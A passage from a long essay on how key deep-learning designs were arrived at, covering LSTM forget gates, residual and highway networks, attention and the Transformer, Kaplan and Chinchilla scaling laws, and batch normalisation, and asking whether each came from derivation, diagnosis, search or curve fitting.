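Adding a constant, or *bias*, to the gate's input fixes this by making the gate start nearly open. With a bias of 1, f starts at about 0.73, and about 4% of the signal survives ten steps. Gers and colleagues recommended this, but 15 years later Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about it.

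### Testing the design against search

By 2015 many researchers suspected that the LSTM was needlessly complicated. Jozefowicz and colleagues called it "ad-hoc" and said that the purpose of many of its components wasn't obvious. Two groups ran large numbers of experiments to test whether another design would do better.

In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared the standard LSTM, which includes a forget gate, with eight variants that each differed from it in one way. They tested each design on identifying speech sounds, reading handwriting from pen movements and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each combination of design and task, they tried 200 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time.

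None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate or the squashing function on the output made the results significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing the input or output gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition but not music. Removing some other parts, including the "peephole" connections that let the gates read the cell's state, did not make the results significantly worse. Connecting the gates to one another, as in the original design, never helped and made the music results worse, so not all of the inventors' choices were good.

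Because each variant changed only one thing, Greff and colleagues could have missed better designs that changed several things at once. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) notes that they never tried a cell with only the forget gate, and cites a 2016 study in which a similarly simplified LSTM matched the standard one at speech synthesis. Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, also worked on Greff's study, although it gave every variant the same amount of tuning.

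Jozefowicz and colleagues searched much more widely. Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs, starting with the LSTM and a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It repeatedly picked one and altered it at random, for example by swapping an activation function or replacing a multiplication with an addition. Each new design first had to memorise five symbols and repeat them. About 1,000 of the 10,000 designs tested passed and went on to harder tasks. In total, the researchers evaluated 230,000 combinations of designs and hyperparameters.

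The table shows some of the results. The first two tasks were predicting the digits of a sum and predicting the next character of artificial XML, a format with nested tags. The third was predicting words in news text, measured by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Design | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML, accuracy | News text, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
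| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1, found by the search | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

The search found designs that beat the LSTM on some tasks, but none that beat both the LSTM and the GRU in every condition. On news text, the LSTM clearly beat the search's best designs when the researchers used dropout. The most useful recommendation from the 230,000 evaluations was Gers and colleagues' old advice about the forget-gate bias.

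This is good evidence that reasoning had reached a design that trial and error couldn't easily improve on, at least among similar ones, but not that the LSTM was close to the best possible. The search started from the LSTM and the GRU, and Jozefowicz and colleagues admit that its three best finds all resembled the GRU. Two years later the Transformer, which has no recurrent memory, began to replace the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues use the LSTM as their baseline, so their total excludes whatever it saved over earlier networks.

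### Deeper networks that got worse

A similar problem arises when a network has many layers, because the error signal has to pass back through each of them. The Microsoft researchers who introduced *residual networks* in 2015 did not think these networks solved the problem by stopping gradients from vanishing, although most accounts give that explanation. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the trouble with deep networks to vanishing or exploding gradients.

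He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained "plain" image networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network should have been better, but its first guess was wrong for 28.54% of the test images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. It also did worse on the images it had trained on, so memorising them wasn't the cause. He and colleagues called this the *degradation problem*.

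They argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause, because their networks used batch normalisation, which kept the forward signals from fading, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes too. Training for three times as long didn't remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for future research.

Their remedy came from a thought experiment. A trained 18-layer network can be extended to 34 layers, with exactly the same error, by adding 16 layers that copy their input. So if training a 34-layer network gives a higher error, gradient descent must have trouble making a stack of layers copy its input.

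The usual design makes copying surprisingly hard. As *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016) explains, a standard layer whose weights are all zero outputs zero, and the weights start out scattered around zero. To pass on its input unchanged, the layer has to learn a very particular set of weights. He and colleagues therefore added a *shortcut* around every few layers that carries the input past them and adds it to their output:

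y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers compute. Now the layers can copy the input by driving their weights to zero, and they only have to learn the difference, or residual, between the input and the best output.

The shortcuts made little difference at 18 layers, where the error with them was 27.88%. At 34 layers they reduced the error from 28.54% to 25.03%, with the same number of parameters and almost the same amount of arithmetic. A 152-layer residual network reached 21.43%, compared with 28.07% for VGG-16, a leading 2014 network that needs about a third more arithmetic per image. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition, with the correct label missing from its top five predictions for 3.57% of the images.

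On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best residual network of that depth reached 6.43%. He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers, which classified almost all its training images correctly but had a test error of 7.93%. They attributed this to overfitting. To check their reasoning, they measured the layers' outputs, which were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones and smaller still in deeper residual networks, as they would expect if each layer were making a small correction to its input.

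The residual network counts as a case of diagnosis, although the diagnosis was less complete than Hochreiter's. Its inventors openly said they didn't know why training failed, which makes it more believable that the reasoning they published is how they arrived at the design.

### The gradient formula came a year later

In a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out how signals travel through a residual network. If every block simply adds its output to its input, the input to block L is the input to an earlier block l plus everything in between:

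x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

The gradient of the loss E at block l is then

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂(F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1}))/∂x_l)

In a plain network, the gradient passes back through a long product of weights, which can shrink towards zero. In a residual network, the gradient is multiplied by 1 plus a second term that depends on the weights. The 1 passes the gradient directly to any earlier block, whatever the weights are. The second term is very unlikely to cancel the 1, because it would have to be exactly −1 for every example.

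The formula also gives a reason not to modify the shortcut. If each shortcut multiplies its input by λ, the 1 in the formula becomes λ^(L−l). With λ = 0.5 and 54 blocks, that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. He and colleagues tested this scaling and several other shortcut designs in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, and reported the median of five runs for each.

| Shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| Input unchanged | 6.61% |
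| Learned gate on the shortcut only, starting almost open | 6.91% |
| Learned gates on both the shortcut and the layers, best starting value | 8.70% |
| An extra learned layer on the shortcut | 12.22% |
| Shortcut and layers both halved | 12.35% |
| Shortcut halved, shortcut with dropout, or no shortcut | Above 20% |

A learned gate or layer on the shortcut could have copied its input exactly, so the higher error shows a difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the network can represent. In the 2015 experiments with 34 layers, a learned layer on every shortcut gave slightly lower error than leaving most shortcuts unchanged. A researcher who compared the designs only at that depth would have chosen the one with higher error at 110 layers.

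The 2015 networks also applied an activation function called ReLU after each addition, which sets negative numbers to zero and so interferes with the direct path. He and colleagues wanted to remove it from that path. They knew from the analysis what to aim for but not how to rearrange the block, so they compared several orders of the same components. Some made the network worse, including one that left the path clear but could only add positive numbers to it. The best order put both normalisation and ReLU before the layers' weights. It cut a 1,001-layer network's error from 7.61% to 4.92%. On ImageNet it cut a 200-layer network's error from 21.8% to 20.7%, but changed a 152-layer network's error by only 0.2 points.

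This improvement came partly from derivation and partly from search. Part of the benefit also surprised its inventors. At 164 layers, the new order ended with slightly higher training loss but lower test error. The inventors attributed this to batch normalisation, and the gradient formula doesn't predict it.

### Who invented the shortcut

Seven months before the first paper on residual networks, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had reported training networks with hundreds of layers. They took the idea from the LSTM. A recurrent network that reads 100 words is much like a network of 100 layers, so a gate that preserves information across words should also preserve it across layers. Each layer computes

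y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x))

where H is the usual computation and T is a gate between 0 and 1. When T is 0, the layer copies its input.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) wrote in *Training Very Deep Networks* that their early experiments used blocks closely resembling an LSTM "unrolled in time". They also started the gates biased towards copying, following Gers and colleagues' advice for the forget gate. They tested plain and highway networks with 100 random hyperparameter settings each at every depth. On handwritten digits, the 100-layer highway network had a loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of similar size. Highway networks are also derived, because the researchers applied an existing argument about time steps to layers.

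Schmidhuber has argued for years that his group deserves credit for residual learning. His *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) gives a timeline of the idea and notes that the 2015 paper from Microsoft had become the most cited scientific article of the century. His case starts with Hochreiter's thesis, which akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, dates to 15 June 1991 and credits with proposing residual connections of weight 1.0 to keep gradients from vanishing. The LSTM's memory cell has the same form as a residual block, since both add a change to the old state. Highway networks applied this form across the layers of a deep network.

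The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* describes a residual network as a highway network with its gates open. This is true of the general formula, where gate T controls the computation, gate C controls the copying, and setting both to 1 gives H(x) + x. But Srivastava and colleagues fixed C at 1 − T, so the two gates could never both be fully open in the networks they trained. The closest match, with both at 0.5, is the halved design, which had a 12.35% error in the 2016 tests.

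Kaiming He and colleagues cited highway networks in 2015 and called them concurrent work. They pointed out that their own shortcuts have no parameters and never close, and that highway networks hadn't shown better accuracy at depths beyond 100 layers. On CIFAR-10, the 32-layer highway network had done worse than the 19-layer one, although it had only about half as many parameters. The 2016 experiments suggest the differences between the two kinds of shortcut matter a great deal at 110 layers.

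A participant in a 2025 forum discussion of *Who invented deep residual learning?* found this the most sympathetic of Schmidhuber's complaints about credit but called some of the others tenuous. A common reply is that people tend to credit an idea to whoever shows why it matters. Shortcuts are also older than either group's networks. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that people had long trained networks with an extra connection from input to output.

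Understanding played a large part in the discovery of residual networks, whichever side of the dispute is right. They came from the gradient calculation of 1991 if they descend from the LSTM, and from a diagnosed fault in training if He and colleagues arrived at them separately.

### Depth without shortcuts

He and colleagues' claim that gradients weren't to blame has not held up entirely. A gradient can be a reasonable size and still carry little useful information. In 2017 Balduzzi and colleagues found that in deep networks without shortcuts, the gradients for similar inputs become almost unrelated, like random noise, and that with shortcuts this happens much more slowly as depth increases. In 2019 Yang and colleagues calculated that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in networks without shortcuts. He and colleagues measured a 34-layer network, where this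 growth may have been too small to notice.

Experiments by other researchers confirm that shortcuts reduce the degradation problem without removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that going from 32 to 44 layers made training loss about 3.5 times worse in simplified plain networks, but only about 1.5 times worse in simplified residual networks.

Later theoretical work showed that very deep networks could also be trained without shortcuts. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues derived mathematically how to choose the starting weights of a plain image network so that signals passing through it, forwards or backwards, keep their size in every direction. With these weights, they trained plain networks of 10,000 layers.

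It hasn't replaced shortcuts, probably because they are simple and work with many designs. In 2023 a group led by Bobby He trained Transformers without shortcuts or normalisation, using modified attention to keep signals intact. These networks matched standard Transformers but needed about five times as many training steps. That gives a rough idea of how much shortcuts help, though better methods might narrow the gap.

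### Where the two designs stand now

Transformers have used shortcuts around every attention operation and every block of ordinary layers since 2017, and nearly all leading language models of 2025 and 2026 still do. The argument for keeping the path clear is also still useful. In a late 2025 paper, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek studied networks with several parallel shortcuts and learned mixing between them. The mixing improved results but made large training runs unstable, because it did not preserve the signal. They restricted the mixing to keep the signal roughly the same size, the same concern He and colleagues had about λ.

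The LSTM has almost disappeared from leading language models, although Hochreiter's group trained a modernised version with 7 billion parameters in 2025. But recurrence has partly returned. Attention needs more computation for each new word as the text gets longer, while a recurrent layer's memory stays the same size, so some recent models combine the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses a gated recurrent layer in three out of every four layers and attention in the fourth. The recurrent layers have a learned decay of the old memory, which does the same job as the LSTM's forget gate.

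## How the Transformer and compute-optimal scaling were found

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the log gain in language models up to 2023 to the Transformer and to a better split of training compute between parameters and data. The Transformer came from reasoning about the weaknesses of recurrent networks, while researchers found the better split by training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results.

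### A summary too short for the sentence

In 2014 a typical neural translation system had two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder generated the translation from that list alone. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Cho and colleagues showed that year that translations got worse quickly as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length summary was the bottleneck. They kept the encoder's output for every source word, and had the decoder compute a fresh weighted average before writing each new word:

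c_i = Σ_j w_ij·h_j

Here h_j is the encoder's output at source word j, and w_ij is how much that word matters for output word i. A small network scored how well each source word matched the decoder's current state, and the scores were then converted into positive weights that add up to 1. This was the first form of attention to become widely used in translation. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the most weight to "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European".

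To test the conjecture, they trained the old and new designs on the same data, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Longest training sentence | Fixed-length summary | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |

The attention model trained only on short sentences beat the older design trained on longer ones, and the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words did no worse on longer sentences. In one long sentence about hospital admissions, the older design translated the beginning well but then rendered a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health.

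Attention counts as diagnosed because researchers had measured a fault, and its inventors named a cause, built a remedy and checked that the fault went away. The case for calling it derived is weaker. It takes no experiment to see that 1,000 numbers can't hold a sentence of arbitrary length, but that doesn't single out a weighted average as the remedy.

### Removing the recurrent network

For the next three years, nearly everyone who used attention combined it with a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues justified this by comparing how different kinds of layer behave on a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers. A convolutional layer mixes each word with its neighbours, k words at a time.

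| Layer | Arithmetic grows as | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n²·d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | 1 | log_k n at best |

"Attention Is All You Need" mainly criticized recurrent networks for processing words in sequence. A recurrent network can't process word 40 until it has finished word 39, so a chip built to do thousands of operations at once can't process all the words of a sentence in parallel. The chip can process many sentences at once, but long sentences take more memory, so fewer of them fit.

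Vaswani and colleagues also wanted short paths between distant words, which attention connects in a single step. They cited a 2001 paper on gradient flow by Hochreiter, Bengio, Frasconi and Schmidhuber as evidence that long paths make learning hard. Their case for replacing the LSTM thus rested partly on the same analysis that had led to it.

Attention even needed less arithmetic than recurrence for the sentences of the time. With vectors of size d = 512, as in the base model, an attention layer needs roughly a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer to process a 50-word sentence, ignoring constants. "Attention Is All You Need" acknowledged one drawback, that averaging over many words blurs detail. To counteract this, the model runs several smaller attention operations, or *heads*, in parallel.

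One detail of the Transformer, the scaling of its match scores, came from a calculation. The Transformer scores the match between two words by multiplying two lists of d_k numbers entry by entry and adding up the products (a *dot product*). In earlier experiments, this method without scaling did worse than Bahdanau and colleagues' small scoring network when the lists were long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the scores were getting too large. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product also has variance 1, so the sum has variance d_k and a typical size of √d_k.

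With d_k = 64, typical scores are around 8. Two words whose scores differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. The model then attends almost entirely to one word, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect on the weights, so the gradient is tiny. Dividing every score by √d_k, which is 8, reduces the difference to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

This scaling factor is derived, because the calculation gives its exact value. It could also be called diagnosed, because a measured weakness prompted the calculation. The paper doesn't report results without the factor, so it doesn't show how much the factor helped.

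### How much they tinkered

Most of the other settings came from experiments. Vaswani and colleagues' base model scored 25.8 BLEU on English-to-German translation, and they published results for 18 variants of it. The score was 24.9 with one attention head, 25.8 with 8 or 16, and 25.4 with 32. It was 23.7 with two layers, 25.8 with six and 25.5 with eight. Replacing the sine waves that mark word order with learned numbers made almost no difference.

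"Attention Is All You Need" reports only some of the variants its team tried. According to a footnote on contributions, Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", and Llion Jones experimented with others. Also according to the footnote, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to evaluate the idea, while Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing positions.

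By this account, the idea of dropping recurrence came before the experiments, and it then took a great deal of trial and error to make it work. I wouldn't call the whole design "derived", because the comparison of layers doesn't determine the number of heads, the shortcuts or the dropout. "Diagnosed" is the best single label, since the inventors identified two known weaknesses of recurrent networks and chose a design that removes both. The strongest case for "searched" is that there were many variants and that the inventors didn't foresee the Transformer's most valuable property.

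### Did anyone predict the better exponent?

The Transformer's loss falls more steeply than the LSTM's as training compute grows, so its advantage is larger at larger compute budgets. Neither of the inventors' main arguments predicts this.

Parallelism saves time by running operations side by side, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't account for a gain measured in FLOP, although Sanderson and colleagues call it the Transformer's key benefit. It did make it practical to train with enough compute to benefit from the steeper curve.

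The argument about path length comes closer to explaining the Transformer's advantage. When OpenAI researchers compared LSTMs with Transformers in 2020, the LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage just as well but fell behind on later words, where long paths would be expected to hurt them. Still, the argument doesn't imply that the gap grows with compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model and a larger one and compared them with published systems, which isn't enough to show that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows.

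However, Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2017 one by Hestness and colleagues, that found little change in scaling exponents from one architecture to another.

Direct evidence for a difference came four years later from speech models. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon to predict the next moments of sound, using 23,000 hours of voice recordings. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but as compute C grew, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as C^−0.167 for the LSTM and C^−0.197 for the Transformer. Halving it took about 64 times the compute for the LSTM and 34 times for the Transformer.

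By the algebra used earlier for text, the Transformer's gain on speech grows as C^0.18, or about 1.5× for every tenfold rise in compute, compared with about 2.1× on text. The gain grows with compute in both studies, but they use different data and different measures of loss, so comparing them doesn't confirm how fast it grows.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs in more than 100 models of up to 40 billion parameters, but didn't include the LSTM. The plain Transformer improved fastest with scale, though it wasn't the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found, did well at small sizes but lost its advantage at larger ones. Every model trained for the same number of steps, rather than the compute-optimal number for its size, so the measured rates of improvement may be off.

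These results suggest that people found the Transformer's exponent by scaling up many designs and seeing which kept improving. A lab that chose among Tay and colleagues' designs using small models could easily have picked a different one. The inventors' reasoning explains why they built a network without recurrence, but not why its advantage keeps growing with scale. That growth accounts for much of the 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer.

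When Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer in 2017, they predicted the Transformer's main weakness. Attention compares every word with every other, so a text of 100,000 words needs about 10 billion comparisons per layer. Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each word attend only to nearby words. In 2019 Child and colleagues had each word attend to a number of earlier words proportional to the square root of the text's length, which reduces the total to around 32 million.

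Removing the n² term altogether has been harder. Tay and colleagues tested the Performer, whose computation grows linearly with n. Scaling it from base to large improved its loss by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the plain Transformer. As of 2026, most leading models still use attention in at least part of the network, but modify the 2017 design with rotary position encoding, mixture of experts or, as in Qwen3-Next, some recurrent layers.

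### Kaplan's advice to build bigger models

After the Transformer, researchers still had to work out how large a model to train with a given budget. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

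They also fitted a formula for loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training updates S:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are constants. With a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer updates. They wrote S in terms of compute, allowing for the best batch size, and found the N that gives the lowest loss. The calculation gave N ∝ C^0.71, and the best sizes in their experiments followed N ∝ C^0.73.

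By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. At the time, researchers usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a larger model, stopped earlier, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

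Laboratories built larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so at least one had to fail by then. They stressed that these numbers were very uncertain, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, training Gopher took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

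### Chinchilla and equal scaling

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied the same question by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths, found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets, and fitted a power law to the winning sizes.
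- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and they fitted a curve to find its lowest point.
- **Loss formula.** They fitted the loss formula given earlier, which has the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the final losses.

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the loss formula and minimizing over N gives the best model size, N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). At that size, the drop in loss from slightly more parameters equals the rise in loss from slightly less data. If α and β are equal, then as compute increases, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

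| Method | Exponent for model size | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | Not given |

All three methods suggested that when a model doubles in size, its training text should double or slightly more than double. For Gopher's computing budget, the estimated best size was 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same computing budget to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%.

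This was a demanding test, because Gopher's compute budget is about 190 times the largest of the nine that Hoffmann and colleagues had studied. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokeniser, a different mix of the same data, and AdamW instead of Adam, which they found helped. They also had only two comparable models at that scale.

The loss formula has held up less well than the advice. Its range in the table is very narrow and excludes both other estimates. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data and concluded that a range so narrow would require hundreds of thousands of training runs. Their refitted formula agreed with the other two methods. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.7× for the better split uses the original coefficients, which is another reason to treat it as rough.

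### What misled the earlier fit

Kaplan and colleagues' power laws fitted their data closely, but several choices in their experiments made the exponent for model size too high. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the same number of steps in every run, and used the loss partway through to estimate what shorter training would achieve. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there.

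That made short runs look bad. At a small budget, a large model can only be trained briefly, so small models seemed better than they were. With larger budgets the runs were longer and the penalty faded, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it really does.

Gundlach and colleagues summarise two later explanations of why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differ, one by Porian and colleagues and the other by Pearce and Song in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). The proposed causes are the small size of the models, the length of the warmup and the way of counting parameters.

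The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in total. That is a negligible part of a long run but can take up most of a short one, so it too made short runs look worse.

They also left the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count because the scaling laws came out cleaner that way. The table holds most of a small model's parameters. With their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 6.4 million parameters in the table and 0.4 million elsewhere, while a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has only 80 million in the table and about 1.5 billion elsewhere. From the smaller network to the larger, the parameter count rises about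 3,750-fold without the table but only a little over 220-fold with it.

Part of Hoffmann and colleagues' gain therefore came from correcting a mistake that an earlier fit had introduced. Both results count as fitted. Chinchilla's rule could be called searched, because it drew on a search for the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine compute budgets. But a search at Gopher's budget would have taken too much compute, so the fit supplied the answer there. The rule could also be called derived, because the calculation gave a model size before anyone trained the model, but the exponents in that calculation came from a sweep.

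### Why current models ignore the ratio

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run.

Under the loss formula, a model half the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss by training on about 2.4 times as much text. This takes only about 21% more training compute, and each later use of the model takes roughly half the compute. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. They estimated that a model 0.6 times the optimal size needs about 20% more training compute, and noted that smaller models are useful when the cost of running them matters.

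As a result, a model that looks inefficient by training compute alone may be a sensible choice overall. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on training compute don't count this kind of saving.

### Is a fitted law a form of understanding?

The best argument that a fitted scaling law counts as understanding comes from Chinchilla. The fit, based on much smaller training runs, predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would do better with the same compute, and it did. A lab can use such a law to choose a model size without training several sizes at full scale. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

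The researchers also had reasons for the formulas they chose. Kaplan and colleagues required theirs to give sensible results for unlimited data or an unlimited model size, and Hoffmann and colleagues based theirs on a standard way of breaking down a learner's error.

The law that Kaplan and colleagues proposed is the best argument against counting scaling laws as understanding. It fitted well over several orders of magnitude but led its users to allocate compute poorly, and they couldn't tell from the law where the error lay. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in an appendix that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their proposed laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Correcting the exponent took another large set of training runs. Someone who understood why loss depends on model size and data as it does might have spotted the problem sooner.

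I think this history supports separating fitted results from derived and diagnosed ones. A fit can provide excellent knowledge of how to train a network but little insight into the network itself.

Explanations of the scaling laws came later. In a paper first released in 2021, Bahri and colleagues related the exponents to the structure of the data. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), the loss left after learning n skills is the sum over the remaining skills, which falls roughly as n^−s. The power law in the loss would then come from a power law in how often each skill is useful.

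Researchers have proposed several rival explanations of neural scaling laws. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) attributes them to redundancy. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) starts from training's tendency to favour some solutions over others, and derives the laws from how loss changes as the overall size of the weights grows. Simon and colleagues still regard the question as open.

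Gundlach and colleagues note that theoretical work often treats the data as the main influence on how loss scales. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same text have different exponents. The 2025 work on implicit bias is easier to reconcile with such a difference, because it finds the same kinds of law across architectures but exponents that depend on the details of the model and its training. The people who chose the Transformer in 2017 had none of this work, and a theory in which the data alone set the exponent would not have led them to expect a steeper curve.

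## How normalisation, activations, position encodings and optimisers were found

The Transformer's inventors had reasons for removing recurrence, but those reasons didn't predict how the design would scale. Similarly, several smaller parts of today's language models worked even though their inventors gave no reason for them, or gave one that later research contradicted. One related method, the maximal-update parametrisation, came out of mathematical theory and saves a kind of compute that ablations don't measure.

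### Batch normalisation

The inputs to each layer of a network keep changing during training because the layers below it are learning too. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) named this *internal covariate shift* and argued that it slows training. In a network of sigmoid units, for example, changes in the lower layers can push a unit's input towards the flat ends of the sigmoid curve, where little of the error signal gets through. Researchers already knew that networks learn faster when their input data have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so Ioffe and Szegedy proposed normalising the inputs of every layer in the same way.

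Their early experiments showed that the gradient has to take the rescaling into account. Suppose a layer adds a learned constant b to its input, and a separate step then subtracts the average. If the gradient ignores the subtraction, gradient descent changes b to lower the loss, the subtraction cancels the change, and the loss stays where it was. The next step changes b again, and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up when they normalised outside the gradient step. They therefore made normalisation part of the network, using the average and variance of each unit over the current batch of examples:

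x̂ = (x − average)/√variance

y = γx̂ + β

The network learns γ and β, so it can restore the original scale where that works better. With this change, a leading image network matched its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Part of the speedup came from a higher learning rate, which normalisation had made safe.

Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image network with and without batch normalisation and found that the layers' inputs were about equally stable in both. Then they added random noise after each normalisation, changing the noise's average and variance at every step. This made the inputs less stable than in the unnormalised network, but the noisy network still trained much better than the unnormalised one, and almost as well as the one with batch normalisation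 and no noise. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalised network stopped it from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also defined the shift more broadly, as how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers below it are updated. Batch normalisation left this about the same or increased it. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the unnormalised version had almost no shift. The normalised version's gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet it trained far better.

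*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) argues that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and training can take larger steps. Early in training, normalisation reduced how much the gradient changed along its own direction by a factor of nearly 100. The paper proves a version of this result and reports that other ways of rescaling worked about as well, even ones that made layer inputs less stable. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a different explanation, that normalisation lets training adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately. It also cites Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that nobody had rigorously shown that batch normalisation works by reducing covariate shift.

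Batch normalisation best fits the label "diagnosed", because Ioffe and Szegedy named a fault and built a remedy for it, though the fault they named was probably not the one they fixed. Their reasoning still led them to normalise inside the network and to let the gradient pass through the normalisation calculation. They also said that gradients would depend less on the scale of the weights, allowing higher learning rates, and this claim has held up much better than their diagnosis. Whether batch normalisation counts as a product of understanding or a lucky find depends on whether the explanation has to be correct or only has to have led to the method.

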